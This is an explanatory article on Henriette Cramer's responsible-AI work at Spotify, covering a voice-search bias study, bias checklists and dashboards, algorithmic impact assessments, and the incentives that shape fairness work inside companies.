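# Henriette Cramer on what responsible-AI work inside companies can achieve

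## Who Henriette Cramer is, and why Cramer thinks principles are not enough

Henriette Cramer is a researcher and practitioner in AI quality and safety who led responsible-AI strategy at Spotify. Responsible-AI work inside an organisation aims to find, prevent and repair harm from its AI and other automated systems. Spotify called it "algorithmic responsibility". Cramer came to this work from the study of trust. For her doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, she measured how people reacted to spam filters, an art recommender, in-car agents and robots (*People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems*, 2010). She also worked at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science and at Yahoo, according to her biography in *Safe(r) AI* (2026), Digital Futures' announcement of an online seminar that February.

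At Spotify, Cramer led research on voice interaction. From about 2018, she and several colleagues also ran an effort on algorithmic bias, which gave product teams (the engineers, designers and managers who build and own a feature) a checklist and dashboards. *Translation, Tracks and Data* (2019) describes both tools. She later became Director of Algorithmic Impact in the Trust and Safety team, her title in *Responsibly Balancing What Goes Into Your Personalized Recommendations*, a Spotify interview from around the launch of the company's AI DJ. Her team was small for a service with more than 400 million users. In March 2022, a Tech Brew reporter found at least two full-time members on LinkedIn and three open posts (*Spotify looks to staff up AI ethics team*). By February 2026 Cramer had left Spotify and founded PaperMoon AI in San Francisco.

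Cramer wrote most of these publications on the subject with co-authors. The rest are talk slides, abstracts and a few answers in company interviews. The slides usually state a conclusion in one line, without the reasoning behind it, so the reasoning has to come from the joint papers and is shared by all the co-authors.

An internal (or first-party) audit is a company's review of its own system. In an external audit, outsiders review the system, with or without the company's cooperation. Cramer's work at Spotify was internal.

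Auditors look for two broad types of harm, and a single system can cause both. Cramer and her colleagues took this division from a 2017 keynote by the scholar Kate Crawford. A system causes a harm of allocation when it unfairly withholds opportunities or resources, such as exposure to listeners. It causes a harm of representation when it stereotypes, demeans or under-represents a group of people, for example when the first page of an image search for "CEO" shows only white men.

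### Guidelines without a method

By the spring of 2019, organizations had published many statements about what AI should be like. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for ethics guidelines and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency came up in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them, but there was still a good deal of agreement.

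Jobin and colleagues found less agreement on what the principles meant. The documents differed on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. They also didn't say which principle should take priority in a conflict, and conflicts are easy to find. For example, one common recommendation was to gather larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while another was to give people more control over their data, which may leave a company with less of it. A product team that accepted both would still not know what data to collect.

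Cramer had been making the same complaint as one of the people expected to act on researchers' calls to action. Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer (2018), in *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias*, wrote that these calls were "still very hard to apply", because the literature was scattered and engineers had no standard process to follow. "Calls need a how," she said when introducing a 90-minute tutorial at FAT* 2019, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The tutorial's slides are Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic ‘fairness’ into practice*. Cramer also presented the Spotify case study and the recap; Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University presented the rest. Cramer, Holstein and colleagues (2019) based _FAT* 2019 Translation Tutorial_ on their own practical experience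 and on interviews and surveys with people in industry.

Two more lines from the introduction set limits on what a "how" could be. "You don't model your way to a fair world" is a warning to engineers who expect a better algorithm to finish the job, and the next line on the slide is blunter: "You don't 'solve' this." "Not everything should be built" means that a team must be able to drop a project. Wortman Vaughan's part of the tutorial likewise advised teams to "be willing to abort" when they define a task, but it listed the question of how companies should decide which tasks to pursue and which to avoid as open research. Dropping a project is the most drastic remedy, and the tutorial had a principle for it but no method, which is the gap Cramer was complaining about.

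Writing better instructions is not enough, partly because people disagree about what fairness is. Cramer's slides cite a tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on 21 definitions of it, and Wortman Vaughan's cite a 2017 result by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors to show that no system can satisfy every fairness metric at once. Somebody has to choose, and different choices favour different people. Metcalf (2019), in *Translation Tutorial*, described bias as a property of technical judgements and fairness as a property of value judgements. On that view, someone told to "make the model fair" still has to make the main decision, which is what counts as fair.

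Removing bias from the data doesn't solve the problem either, since every dataset has a slant. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues separated two meanings of the word. In one, bias means unfair discrimination. In the other, it means only that a system has certain characteristics, some of which its makers intended, and every dataset is biased in this sense because none represents the whole world. Skewed data can also produce a skewed algorithm, whose output shapes what users do next and therefore the next round of data. The researchers asked teams to work out which characteristics serve the outcome they want. This is a sensible way to talk to engineers, who might otherwise feel accused. But calling everything biased doesn't show which biases are wrong, so a team still needs the narrower, moral sense of the word to decide what to fix.

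That decision depends heavily on the domain. Cramer's slides add location, interests and subculture to the legally protected categories worth checking, such as gender, race and age, and no general list will name the right subcultures for a music service. A study that Holstein presented at the tutorial offers evidence for this from well beyond Spotify. Holstein and colleagues spoke to product managers from six teams at one large technology company, interviewed another 29 practitioners across ten companies and surveyed 267 people. In the survey, 62% said that help in identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful. One interviewee, whose product scored students, explained that scoring African American students fairly required examples of such students scoring highly, which were very rare in the data. A rule to "collect representative data" would not have helped, since such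 examples would have been just as rare in a representative sample.

Cramer made the same general complaint seven years later. In the abstract for the Digital Futures seminar, she wrote that principles for safer AI were widely recognised but still difficult to apply. Her example by then was red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to expose its failures. She saw no standardised approach to it.

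### Asking for a song by voice

A fault in voice search that Cramer studied with Aaron Springer, then at Spotify and the University of California, Santa Cruz, clearly illustrates the argument. Suppose a listener asks a phone to play "You Da Baddest", a track by the rapper Future. A speech-recognition service turns the sound into text, and a search engine then looks for that text among the track titles. The service favors likely sequences of words, and "da", standard in African American English, is less likely in its training data than "the". Garcia-Gathright and colleagues give the resulting search as "You're the baddest" in their paper and "YouTube Baddest" in the accompanying slides. Neither matches the title, so the listener may not get the song.

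In their 2018 study *Play PRBLMS*, Springer and Cramer set out to find how common such failures were. They worked with an experimental Spotify voice app that had thousands of users and relied on an off-the-shelf recognition service whose inner workings they could not change. First, one researcher tried to play each of the 200 most popular tracks in the United States by voice. About 7% were hard to find. He was an American who spoke Standard American English, presumably the kind of speaker such a service handles best, so other listeners may well have fared worse.

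Nobody can check millions of tracks like this, so they looked for a signal in the usage logs. If people play a song often when they can type or tap, but seldom find it by voice, then something about its name may be getting in the way. For each track they calculated

findability = log(total streams ÷ voice finds).

Despite the label, a higher number means that a track is harder to find by voice. If two songs have a million streams each, and listeners found one by voice 10,000 times and the other 100 times, their ratios are 100 and 10,000. Springer and Cramer flagged every track more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, about one track in twenty would exceed that threshold even if voice search worked perfectly, so a flag only suggested a possible problem. They chose a loose threshold because a false alarm meant making a few inexpensive recordings, while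 a miss could leave listeners unable to find a song by voice.

They ran this screen on the 5,000 most-streamed tracks over four weeks in the summer of 2017. The flagged tracks with English titles had a very different mix of genres from the full set:

| Genre | Share of all 5,000 tracks | Share of flagged tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 36% | 58% |
| Country | 9% | 12% |
| Pop | 32% | 18% |
| Classic and modern rock | 12% | 2% |

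These shares do not prove that voice search worked worse for hip-hop, because people who use voice might prefer other music, as Springer and Cramer acknowledge. But they also found many features of the names that would cause recognition problems, and sorted them into 12 categories. Besides dialect, these include missing spaces ("DONTTRUSTME"), censored swear words, numbers, and sounds that are not words, like Young M.A's "OOOUUU". Adding terms to the recognition service's vocabulary would have dealt with only five of the 12 categories.

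A request for a named song has a correct answer, so Springer and Cramer could separate broken searches from differences in taste. They paid crowdworkers 50 cents a task to record themselves asking for flagged tracks, and collected at least 15 recordings of each type of request. They then ran the recordings through the same recognition service and checked whether the search returned the requested track. If more than a third of the full requests (track and artist together) succeeded, they dismissed the flag as a false alarm. They tested 50 tracks from the top 1,000 and dismissed ten flags. The other 40 tracks were hard to reach by voice, whatever the tastes of voice users. This makes the hip-hop figure more credible, although testing 50 very popular songs cannot confirm the percentages for 5,000.

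The researchers also used the recordings to fix the problem. When the service repeatedly misheard a title in the same way, the wrong text could serve as an alias, so that "skater boy" would lead to "Sk8er Boi". They added aliases for 20 of the 40 tracks, picked at random, and left the other 20 alone. Over the following week, listeners found the tracks with new aliases by voice significantly more often than in the week before (p < 0.001), while the other tracks showed no significant change. Two of the tracks without new aliases did become findable, possibly because the provider had updated its service.

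The result is convincing for a cheap fix, but it is narrow. The test left out titles in other languages and titles containing ethnic slurs. The researchers did not want to pay people to say slurs aloud, though they noted that a live product would have to handle these titles because artists reclaim such words. Not every musician wants to be easy to find, either. Some witch house acts may choose unsearchable names on purpose, while the band Chvrches reportedly chose its spelling so that Google would not confuse it with actual churches, but voice search turned the name back into "churches". So even where a computer can check the answer, someone has to decide whether the artist would want the fix.

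### Gaps that someone intended

Most of what a music service does has no correct answer of this kind. A listener who opens a recommended playlist has not named a song, so there is no identifier to compare with the result. A low share of jazz might mean that the algorithm recommends too little jazz, or that these listeners don't much like it. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues write that "there is no ground truth of human experience, nor behavior."

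In a section of the FAT* tutorial, Cramer suggests that an auditor could compare what the service recommends with what listeners explicitly ask for. But Cramer adds that the music industry is itself unbalanced, so a recommender could match demand perfectly and still pass on an old inequality. Success is also hard to measure. Jazz listeners stay with a playlist longer than the average user, so the same listening time can be a good result in one genre and a poor one in another. A count of recommendations also doesn't distinguish an artist who got one play from an artist who gained a lifelong fan.

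Some differences in exposure are intentional. A new-music playlist favours recent tracks, so an auditor who compared it with the whole catalogue would find an enormous bias against old songs. Nobody should correct that bias, because listeners open the playlist to hear new music. Cramer's slides compare this with the under-representation of certain genres, which "can be argued to be unfair". Both cases can appear in the data as a group of tracks that gets less exposure than its share of the catalogue. Telling them apart requires what the slides call "domain & product knowledge & judgement", from people who know what the playlist is for and who loses by it.

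## How product reviews worked at Spotify

Product teams at Spotify first reviewed their own systems, using the checklist and dashboards that Cramer's group built in 2018 and 2019. Starting in 2021, the company also used more formal algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), in which a team documents a system, its possible harms and how the team will address them.

### The checklist and the dashboards

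The checklist condensed several academic lists of biases into one table, with a row for each type of bias. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues explain that the team wrote down how each bias could affect the product, how urgently to deal with it and what might help. The rows fell into three groups: data, the algorithm and the team, and outcomes.

The version in the slides by Holstein and colleagues has nine rows on data, with questions such as whether the people in the data resemble the people the product is for, whether they behave differently at work, at a party or with their families, whether bots have inflated some of the numbers, and who would not use the product at all. The rows on the algorithm cover side effects of the model's settings, and those on the team cover what its members don't know, which might stop them from recognising an "obvious" problem. For outcomes, teams had to write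 down which gaps between artists or between listeners they intended and which they wanted to avoid. These were probably the most valuable questions, because a team that has listed its intended gaps can't easily explain away a new one later.

Teams that worked through the list found more possible biases than they could handle. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues advised them to weigh how harmful and how common each bias was, along with business priorities, and to consider how biases might compound. They had no formula for weighing these factors. They also suggested starting with a small fix for a narrow case, but warned that a company may treat the first version as the final one.

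In the 2019 tutorial, Cramer concluded that "a didactic tool isn't necessarily a practical day-to-day tool." Engineers can learn from general questions what bias looks like, but a team can't use them to decide what to check first on a particular playlist. Cramer's advice was to "simplify, and simplify some more". Who owned the data or model mattered just as much, because a team can find a fault in something it has no power to change, such as the speech-recognition service in the voice-search study.

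The dashboards were meant to show outcomes at scale, so that each team would not have to build its own analysis. Cramer's slides suggest comparing artists by gender, popularity, genre and locality, and listeners by taste, subculture, gender, age and whether they live in a new market. Someone first has to decide who counts as a local artist, what a genre is, and whether a company should record an artist's gender at all or let artists state it themselves.

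Missing data can also make a chart misleading. Suppose a service knows the gender of 90% of its famous artists but only 30% of its obscure ones. A chart that leaves out artists whose gender is unknown will overrepresent famous artists, and a team could assume it describes all artists. Cramer therefore advised teams to show how much data was missing.

Choosing a baseline is harder, since there may be no neutral one. For example, women might make 30% of the tracks in a catalogue, 20% of the tracks listeners ask for and 22% of the tracks the service recommends. The recommender would look unfair to women compared with the catalogue, but slightly favourable to them compared with the requests. Both comparisons would be correct, so the team would still have to decide which one mattered.

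Cramer said that all the tools had helped, but that a gap remained between the checklist, the dashboards and the case studies. Tools that teams could use on their own were useful. Company-wide tools made it easier to track concrete results but took a lot of hidden work.

### From a checklist to a company-wide process

The main account of the later process is *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024), with Cramer as the last of five authors. It analyses 107 assessments and eight interviews at an unnamed large audio-streaming platform, which is Spotify. A Spotify blog post from September 2022, *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice*, also reports more than a hundred assessments, and its list of five results is almost word for word the one in the paper. The paper's reference list credits that post to Amar Ashar and Cramer. Ashar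 and another author worked at Spotify when the paper appeared, and the acknowledgements thank Spotify's Trust & Safety and product teams.

According to Ashar and colleagues, Spotify set central requirements in 2021 for every team that developed algorithmic systems. It wanted teams to look for harm consistently, prepare for outside regulation and improve recommendations. The requirements included restrictions on data and rules about which infrastructure tools to use. Teams kept ownership of their own systems, since one central group could hardly manage the hundreds of models that a company of this size may run.

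The parts of the company that worked on personalisation, recommendations and subscriptions then received training. Each product team got a trained representative, who helped its managers and engineers through the assessment, reviewed their answers and turned the problems into a roadmap of short-term and long-term work. This gave every team a named person to go to, which the 2019 checklist had not done. But the representatives were reviewing answers they had helped to produce, so the review was not very independent.

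The template had more than two dozen questions about the system, its data, the design of its recommendations, fair outcomes and ownership. Ashar and colleagues reproduce nine of them, lightly edited. Teams had to say whether they had measured unequal outcomes for artists or listeners and, if not, when they planned to. They also had to describe a realistic worst case for society if the system made mistakes, and say what they would most like from an outside adviser or auditor.

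Each assessment was based on the team's own answers. Nobody systematically inspected each model's source code or tested its output. Spotify compared the assessments to maps that highlight where a team should look more closely, perhaps with a technical investigation or an external review. This approach made it feasible to cover a hundred systems in less than a year, but an assessment could easily miss a fault that neither the team nor its representative knew about.

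Coverage also depended on the product teams, which identified the high-priority systems. The 107 assessments covered "a significant portion" of the high-priority personalisation and recommendation systems, but Ashar and colleagues give no percentage. A harmful system that its own team considered unimportant might never have been assessed.

Teams checked whether their systems met the central requirements, but neither the post nor the paper describes what happened to a system that failed, or any power to stop a launch. Spotify applied softer pressure by sharing the assessments with people across the company and putting the resulting work on roadmaps. It may have blocked products by other means, such as legal or privacy review, but the published process has no step for deciding not to build something, an option Cramer had insisted on in 2019.

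### The harms teams named

Ashar and colleagues grouped the teams' answers into three types of harm:

| Type of harm | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Lost opportunity | A model makes compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks |
| Allocation | Lost money | An error ends a genuine user's subscription |
| Representation | Cultural mismatch | A system promotes a podcast in a region where listeners may find it inappropriate |
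| Representation | Under-representation | Listeners see no content in their own language |
| Representation | Loss of agency | Artists have only unsuitable images to choose from |
| Representation | Stereotyping | A system wrongly flags people from a particular group as possible account abusers |
| Quality of service | Weaker performance | Listeners in a new market get less relevant recommendations because the service has little data about them |

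The first example shows that an ordinary rule can cause harm. Requiring a minimum number of tracks is reasonable for a compilation, since two songs are too few to make a good one. But the rule also excludes artists who have just started, who probably need the exposure more than established artists do. Ashar and colleagues do not say whether the team kept the rule.

The table lists the harms that teams thought had occurred or could occur, but not how often each one occurred or how many people it affected. The researchers found that the answers most closely resembled two existing frameworks, including Kate Crawford's division of harms into allocation and representation. This isn't strong evidence for Crawford's categories, because the company had used them to train the teams.

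The teams gave more specific examples than the training material did, and they included possible remedies. Some teams had retrained models, removed data or changed the pool of content an algorithm could draw on, or thought they could. Others suggested more work by human editors. Ashar and colleagues describe both finished and planned work without counting either, so the list of remedies doesn't show how many problems the teams fixed.

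### What got in the way

The obstacles that teams reported fell into three groups: methods, infrastructure and resources.

Teams often didn't know how to measure fairness, or how to tell whether a model performed badly in some regions because the data under-represented them. Speed requirements also limited the analysis, because some systems had to assemble their content within 100 milliseconds of a request. Even with a good measurement, a team might not know whether a difference was large enough to act on, such as one group of artists getting 5% less exposure than another. The template included a question about what each team's threshold was or how it might set one, and the teams in turn asked for acceptable thresholds.

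The infrastructure problems had more to do with the company's history. After reorganisations, some teams had inherited old systems that they didn't fully understand, and others lacked the data to test what they owned. Teams sometimes also traced a problem to an upstream system that another team owned, and had little influence over when that team would fix it. Cramer had raised the same ownership problem in 2019, and it persisted after the move to a formal process.

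Teams lacked the time and engineers to run the tests that the central guidance called for. They found problems through their own assessments but struggled to prioritize fixing them over other commitments. This was a serious weakness because the review process mainly produced a list of further work.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Cramer worked with Lex Beattie and Jessie Smith, then an intern on Spotify's algorithmic impact team, to test one form of guidance that might address the first group of obstacles. In *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* (Smith, Beattie and Cramer, 2023), they collected metrics from 24 research papers and arranged them in a decision tree. They then interviewed 15 practitioners at Spotify, who used the tree to look for a metric that suited a system they knew.

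*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes the study in detail. Practitioners first chose between fairness to providers, such as artists, and fairness to consumers, such as listeners, and then between individuals and groups. For groups of providers, they also chose between how often the groups' work appeared in recommendations and how high it ranked. Each combination of choices led to a family of metrics. One family, for example, measures whether a group of artists gets a set share of the top places in a list.

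Many participants got stuck well before the end of the decision tree. One worried that recommendations might reinforce stereotypes about countries, which could hurt both listeners and artists from those countries, but the tree required choosing between the two groups. Four participants said the choice between individual and group fairness was one of the easiest, yet picked the option that fitted their problem less well. A tool that relies on people noticing their own confusion would not have helped them.

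Another participant took what seemed the easiest path and ended up with metrics of "utility". A product manager would be more likely to approve these because the word was already used for business goals. Smith has some sympathy for this, because a technically correct metric that nobody understands is unlikely to change a decision. The risk is that the company will define fairness as something it already wanted to improve.

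It was also unclear who should choose. Participants wanted product managers to set the broad goal and engineers to work out the details. One recalled that at a previous employer, whichever engineer implemented the metric had ended up making the decision. Another, an engineer, described the process as "a lot of different decisions made by different people, together and separately".

The study was small, and the researchers worked from notes because they did not record the interviews. Some of the confusion may also have come from the tree, which forced a choice between two options where both could apply. Smith and colleagues revised it five times during the interviews and never presented it as finished. Their results still help explain why the assessments left so many questions about methods open. A company can give its teams a catalogue of metrics, but several may be equally valid for the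 same problem, so the teams need someone with the authority to pick one.

### Did the assessments change products?

The 2022 post and the 2024 paper credit the assessments with the same five benefits. The assessments made better data available for tracking the platform's impact, cut the use of data that products didn't need, and led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search. They also helped teams add safeguards against unintended amplification and informed work on dangerous, deceptive and sensitive content.

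Unlike the post, the paper acknowledges that assessments "do not always deliver organizational momentum and solutions" or make their own impact visible. The people who ran the programme are therefore admitting that some assessments produced little more than a document, though they do not estimate how many.

The claim about recommendations and search is the most direct evidence that products changed, but neither text identifies the improvements, gives their size or shows that they would not have happened anyway. The number of assessments shows how much reviewing Spotify did, but neither text measures how much harm the reviews removed. Cramer had helped produce better evidence on a smaller scale in the voice-search study, which had a comparison group. A similar test of the assessments would have been harder, but Spotify could at least have reported a few outcomes before and after the roadmap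 work.

Listeners and artists who had experienced harm did not take part directly in the assessments, which Ashar and colleagues list as a limitation. Spotify did get feedback on the process from members of its Safety Advisory Council. An adviser can point out a type of harm that a team has overlooked, but may not know that a particular musician no longer appears in search results.

The researchers were also studying their own programme, with funding from the company. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the assessments contain trade secrets and private data. All this is a reason to treat the five benefits with caution. The obstacles are easier to believe because they do not make Spotify look good, although a responsible-AI team that reports a shortage of resources is also arguing for more.

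Newer research has not filled the gap. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that companies had moved from improvised efforts towards regular fairness tests, documentation and internal audits. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is much better evidence that the processes have spread than that they work. It also left out research that did not involve practitioners, which could have included studies that measured changes in products directly.

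Deng and colleagues reviewed a study of an impact-assessment template that Bogucka and co-authors designed with AI developers and compliance specialists. The template won praise for matching the requirements of the EU's AI Act while remaining practical to use. That is encouraging, but a team can complete the template without changing its product. For *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 practitioners at large technology companies about how they reduce bias in recommender systems and which metrics they use. This too is evidence of what practitioners report doing, and it cannot establish how those practices affected users.

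## How incentives and team structure decide what reviews can change

Product teams at Spotify that assessed their own systems found problems but struggled to make time to fix them. Before those assessments began, Cramer had helped study why responsible-AI work stalls across the industry. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Cramer was the third of four authors, and the others worked at the consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

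The interviewees came from product management, engineering, law, policy, human resources and several other functions. Their work directly affected machine-learning products, and the researchers excluded people who only did research. They found people through referrals, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. They recorded only 11 of the interviews, and several people asked to check the written notes to protect their anonymity. A sample like this cannot show how common a practice was. It probably also makes the industry look better than it was, because it could not include companies where nobody did responsible-AI work.

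Even in this group, the work was fragile. Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked alone. Fifteen had official responsible-AI roles, and the other 11 volunteered their time on top of their jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. One interviewee said that people who raised algorithmic fairness were asked, "Whose job is this?" In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, though the researchers do not say why.

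*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same situation. Madaio and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, and found that fairness work depended on a few passionate individuals. Teams often discovered problems "by happenstance", such as when two engineers who sat near each other started talking. One participant said "I get paid to go fast", and another felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for raising concerns. Some feared for their careers. The study recruited people who worked on AI systems in general, so the 2021 study probably didn't find lone advocates just because of whom it interviewed.

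### Four questions and three stages

Rakova and colleagues sorted what interviewees told them by four questions that every organisation has to answer, and into three stages. "Prevalent" practices were those interviewees described most often, "emerging" practices existed but were less common, and "aspirational" practices were what interviewees hoped for when asked about an ideal future.

| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
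|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Teams review systems before problems arise | Company-wide frameworks help staff anticipate risks |
| How do we measure success? | Revenue, clicks and other ordinary product metrics | The company has a framework for evaluating responsible-AI projects | Effects on society count as results |
| Which internal structures do we rely on? | Nobody is clearly accountable | Review boards and similar support on top of existing structures | Responsible-AI work is part of every product process |
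| How do we resolve tensions? | Individuals follow their own values and use personal contacts | Rigid incentives discourage people from dealing with tensions | Leaders turn the company's mission into goals for each team |

In most of the interviewees' organisations, managers judged people on work that brought in revenue, and product teams tracked clicks, new users and how many customers left. Someone who prevents a harm gets little credit under these measures, because nothing visible happens. Interviewees therefore translated their work into business terms, arguing, for instance, that a fix before launch costs much less than one afterwards. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none.

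A few organisations had reached the emerging stage. They had frameworks for evaluating risks in their products and rewarded internal education and "risk-taking for the public good". Interviewees wanted responsible-AI goals to be among a product team's key performance indicators (the main numbers by which a company judges a team). They also wanted performance reviews to count qualitative work, and outside groups to help set benchmarks before a launch and monitor the system afterwards.

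A team that runs a music recommender, for example, might move from a single target for listening time to a regular report on which artists get exposure, and finally to an exposure target that the team's manager has to meet. The team would have no reason to act on the report without that target.

### How a new process can make things worse

Rakova and colleagues warn that some emerging practices lead away from the future practitioners want, so progress through the three stages may not be steady. Their main example is rigid incentives. A formal process may relieve individuals of a burden, but if it rewards the wrong behaviour, people have less reason to deal with the ethical problems they find.

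Interviewees mentioned companies that rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. Suppose a ranking model treats new artists badly, and the simplest remedy is to remove one of its inputs. An engineer who builds an elaborate correction on top of the model has far more to show at promotion time than one who deletes the input. The company will tend to get the elaborate correction, and the official process will make that look like success. Inertia keeps these incentives in place. Interviewees said research and product teams struggled to justify responsible-AI projects because competing projects fitted existing metrics better.

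This is a plausible account of how reform goes wrong, but the researchers interviewed people at one point in time and did not follow any company from one stage to the next. They also say that organisations do not change in a straight line from one fixed state to another.

Rakova and colleagues' firmer conclusion is that someone who wants to raise these issues may have to do their own job, do the responsible-AI work, redesign the structures around it, and persuade colleagues to adopt the new structures. Few people are good at all four, and the last two have little to do with machine learning. The researchers wanted companies to give the internal advocacy to full-time staff with the right training, so that everyone else could work on the systems.

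### A veto that nobody can overrule

The researchers presented their early findings at a workshop during a machine-learning conference. The participants came from industry, universities, government and civil society, and had chosen to attend out of interest in the subject. They split into 13 groups of four to six to discuss how to improve an imaginary AI company that followed prevalent practices. Several groups recommended a power of veto, as well as better communication and a balance of internal and external pressure.

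The groups reasoned that a company should ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all before asking how to make it fair. If the system would be too harmful or the problem doesn't need AI, work has to stop. They wanted people at many levels to be able to stop it, including individual employees with whistleblower protection, multidisciplinary internal committees, and outside investors and board members. According to Rakova and colleagues, it matters most that no other consideration can overrule a decision to stop.

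A veto goes further than the interviewees wanted. Most of them imagined compulsory reviews and reports before a team releases a new feature, but a team can write a critical report and release the feature anyway. A veto would also provide a way to drop a project, which Cramer's 2019 tutorial and Spotify's published process both lacked.

The proposal is only a sketch, though, and the paper does not explain what evidence a veto would require or how a company could reverse a mistaken one. An absolute veto for every employee would let one person's error end a useful product, while executives could appoint a veto committee whose members would never use it. The groups did notice that their proposals depended on each other. Open staff meetings, for example, would achieve little unless employees felt safe enough to speak.

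Accessibility, the work of making products usable by people with disabilities, is a partial precedent. A participant told Madaio and colleagues that teams at first would not delay a release over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". The company had a clear checklist, so it did not matter if only one person asked for the check. Other participants wanted something similar for fairness, and one called it a "big red button".

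This is one participant's account, and accessibility is easier to test than fairness between groups of artists. A screen reader either reads out the label on a button or it doesn't, but Spotify's teams did not know how large a gap between those groups should worry them. The power to stop a release is much easier to use when the company has already agreed what counts as a failure.

Employees who have a veto also need to feel safe using it. Ruster's 2025 literature review in *Responsible AI Practices* discusses a 2023 study by Widder and co-authors, who found that software engineers could identify many ethical concerns without a checklist but had difficulty acting on them. Some kept quiet because they needed the money, feared that other employers would blacklist them or depended on the job for a visa. A formal veto would do little for these engineers without strong protection against retaliation.

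### Why one team cannot do the work

Spotify drew a related lesson from its assessments in 2022, writing that algorithmic responsibility "cannot just be the job of one team". It reasoned that improvement takes both technical and organisational change, and that no single group controls both.

Each group knows something the others don't. Product teams know how their systems work and which changes are feasible. Editorial staff understand music and podcasting, so they can recognise a recommendation that makes no sense for a genre. Legal and privacy staff check that an assessment follows the law and the company's data rules. Researchers develop ways to measure harm, and they find out whether methods from the academic literature work in practice.

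Spotify's researchers were excited when software toolkits for measuring fairness first appeared. They and the product teams tested which ones could work with the company's recommendation systems, and found that the toolkits needed continued work before they were practical. Researchers working alone might have given product teams a tool the teams could not use.

Working together also creates communication problems. In the 2021 study, project managers described responsible-AI work in terms of product life cycles, while lawyers talked about pillars and governance guidelines. Deng and colleagues found the same problem across many later studies. Engineers often lacked training in how to explain a fairness audit to designers or managers, and people with backgrounds in ethics, law or design struggled to turn a policy into instructions an engineer could follow.

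*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), an interview study, identifies two main ways practitioners cope: "bridging" between roles and "piggybacking", or attaching fairness work to something the company already does. A team might add a fairness question to a privacy review that every product has to pass anyway. This takes little extra effort and is hard to skip, but privacy reviewers usually want a company to hold less personal data, and a team can't compare outcomes for men and women without data on gender.

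A company also has to decide whether to embed its specialists in product teams or keep them in a central team. Some of the Spotify teams that Ashar and colleagues studied wanted an embedded researcher to help them measure and improve their own system. Others wanted to consult a central team, either for a separate analysis to compare with their own or for a full audit of their product. An embedded specialist learns the product and is present for the team's decisions, but works to the same deadlines and may become reluctant to criticise close colleagues. A central team can compare systems and keep more distance, but may get involved late and know little about the product.

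Spotify combined the two by having a core team of researchers, data scientists and language-processing specialists work with the trained representatives in the product teams. That seems a sensible compromise, but Ashar and colleagues did not compare it with other arrangements. Specialists in either kind of team can still lack the power to change a product team's priorities.

### From "the right thing to do" to performance reviews

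Cramer and her co-authors changed their advice on how to persuade teams to prioritize bias work. In 2018, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues wrote that this work competes with a full roadmap of new features and maintenance, and that a team may think it too risky to change a feature people already use. They recommended presenting the work as a business goal, such as higher quality or better performance across markets, which they found more compelling than "unspecified appeals that addressing bias should be important".

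Six years later, Ashar and colleagues reported on eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and the people who linked product teams to the central team. Employees who felt they had to complete assessments because "it's the right thing to do" were not always motivated, especially if they saw the process as overhead. Vague guidance made this worse, since people were unsure whether their answers would lead to anything. Specific guidance helped by giving them tasks they could finish. Recognition from the company helped too, partly because it showed that leaders cared about the work.

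Ashar and colleagues therefore recommended including responsibility work in goal-setting and performance reviews. They call all this strengthening "intrinsic motivation", a slightly odd label, since praise and a good review are external rewards. The evidence is also thin, as it comes from eight people at one company describing what motivated them, and nobody measured whether teams that received recognition fixed more problems.

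Still, the advice had changed since 2018, when it was about how to argue within a company's existing incentives. The later advice was to change those incentives, which is also what the interviewees in the 2021 study had wanted.

The product-quality argument works well when improving fairness also serves business goals. If a voice search can't find "You Da Baddest", the listener, the artist and Spotify all lose, so a manager can approve the fix without being interested in fairness. The same applies to poor recommendations in a new market, where the company wants to grow.

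The argument from quality is much weaker when the goals conflict. Suppose a team tests a playlist that gives more places to little-known artists, and listeners spend 1% less time on it. The change makes the product worse as measured by listening time, so the argument now favours the established artists. The team could reply that a wider range of artists will keep listeners interested for years. But interviewees in the 2021 study said that product teams work on short timelines and often ignore measures of long-term effects, so the team may never get the chance to prove it. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues do not say what a team should do in such a case.

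Performance reviews would only partly help. An engineer with one target for listening time and another for artists' exposure still needs somebody senior to decide which takes priority. People can also game targets. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that the way companies reward product managers encourages them to "look like they've done the right thing". Another feared that teams would meet any fixed number on a checklist without making the product fairer.

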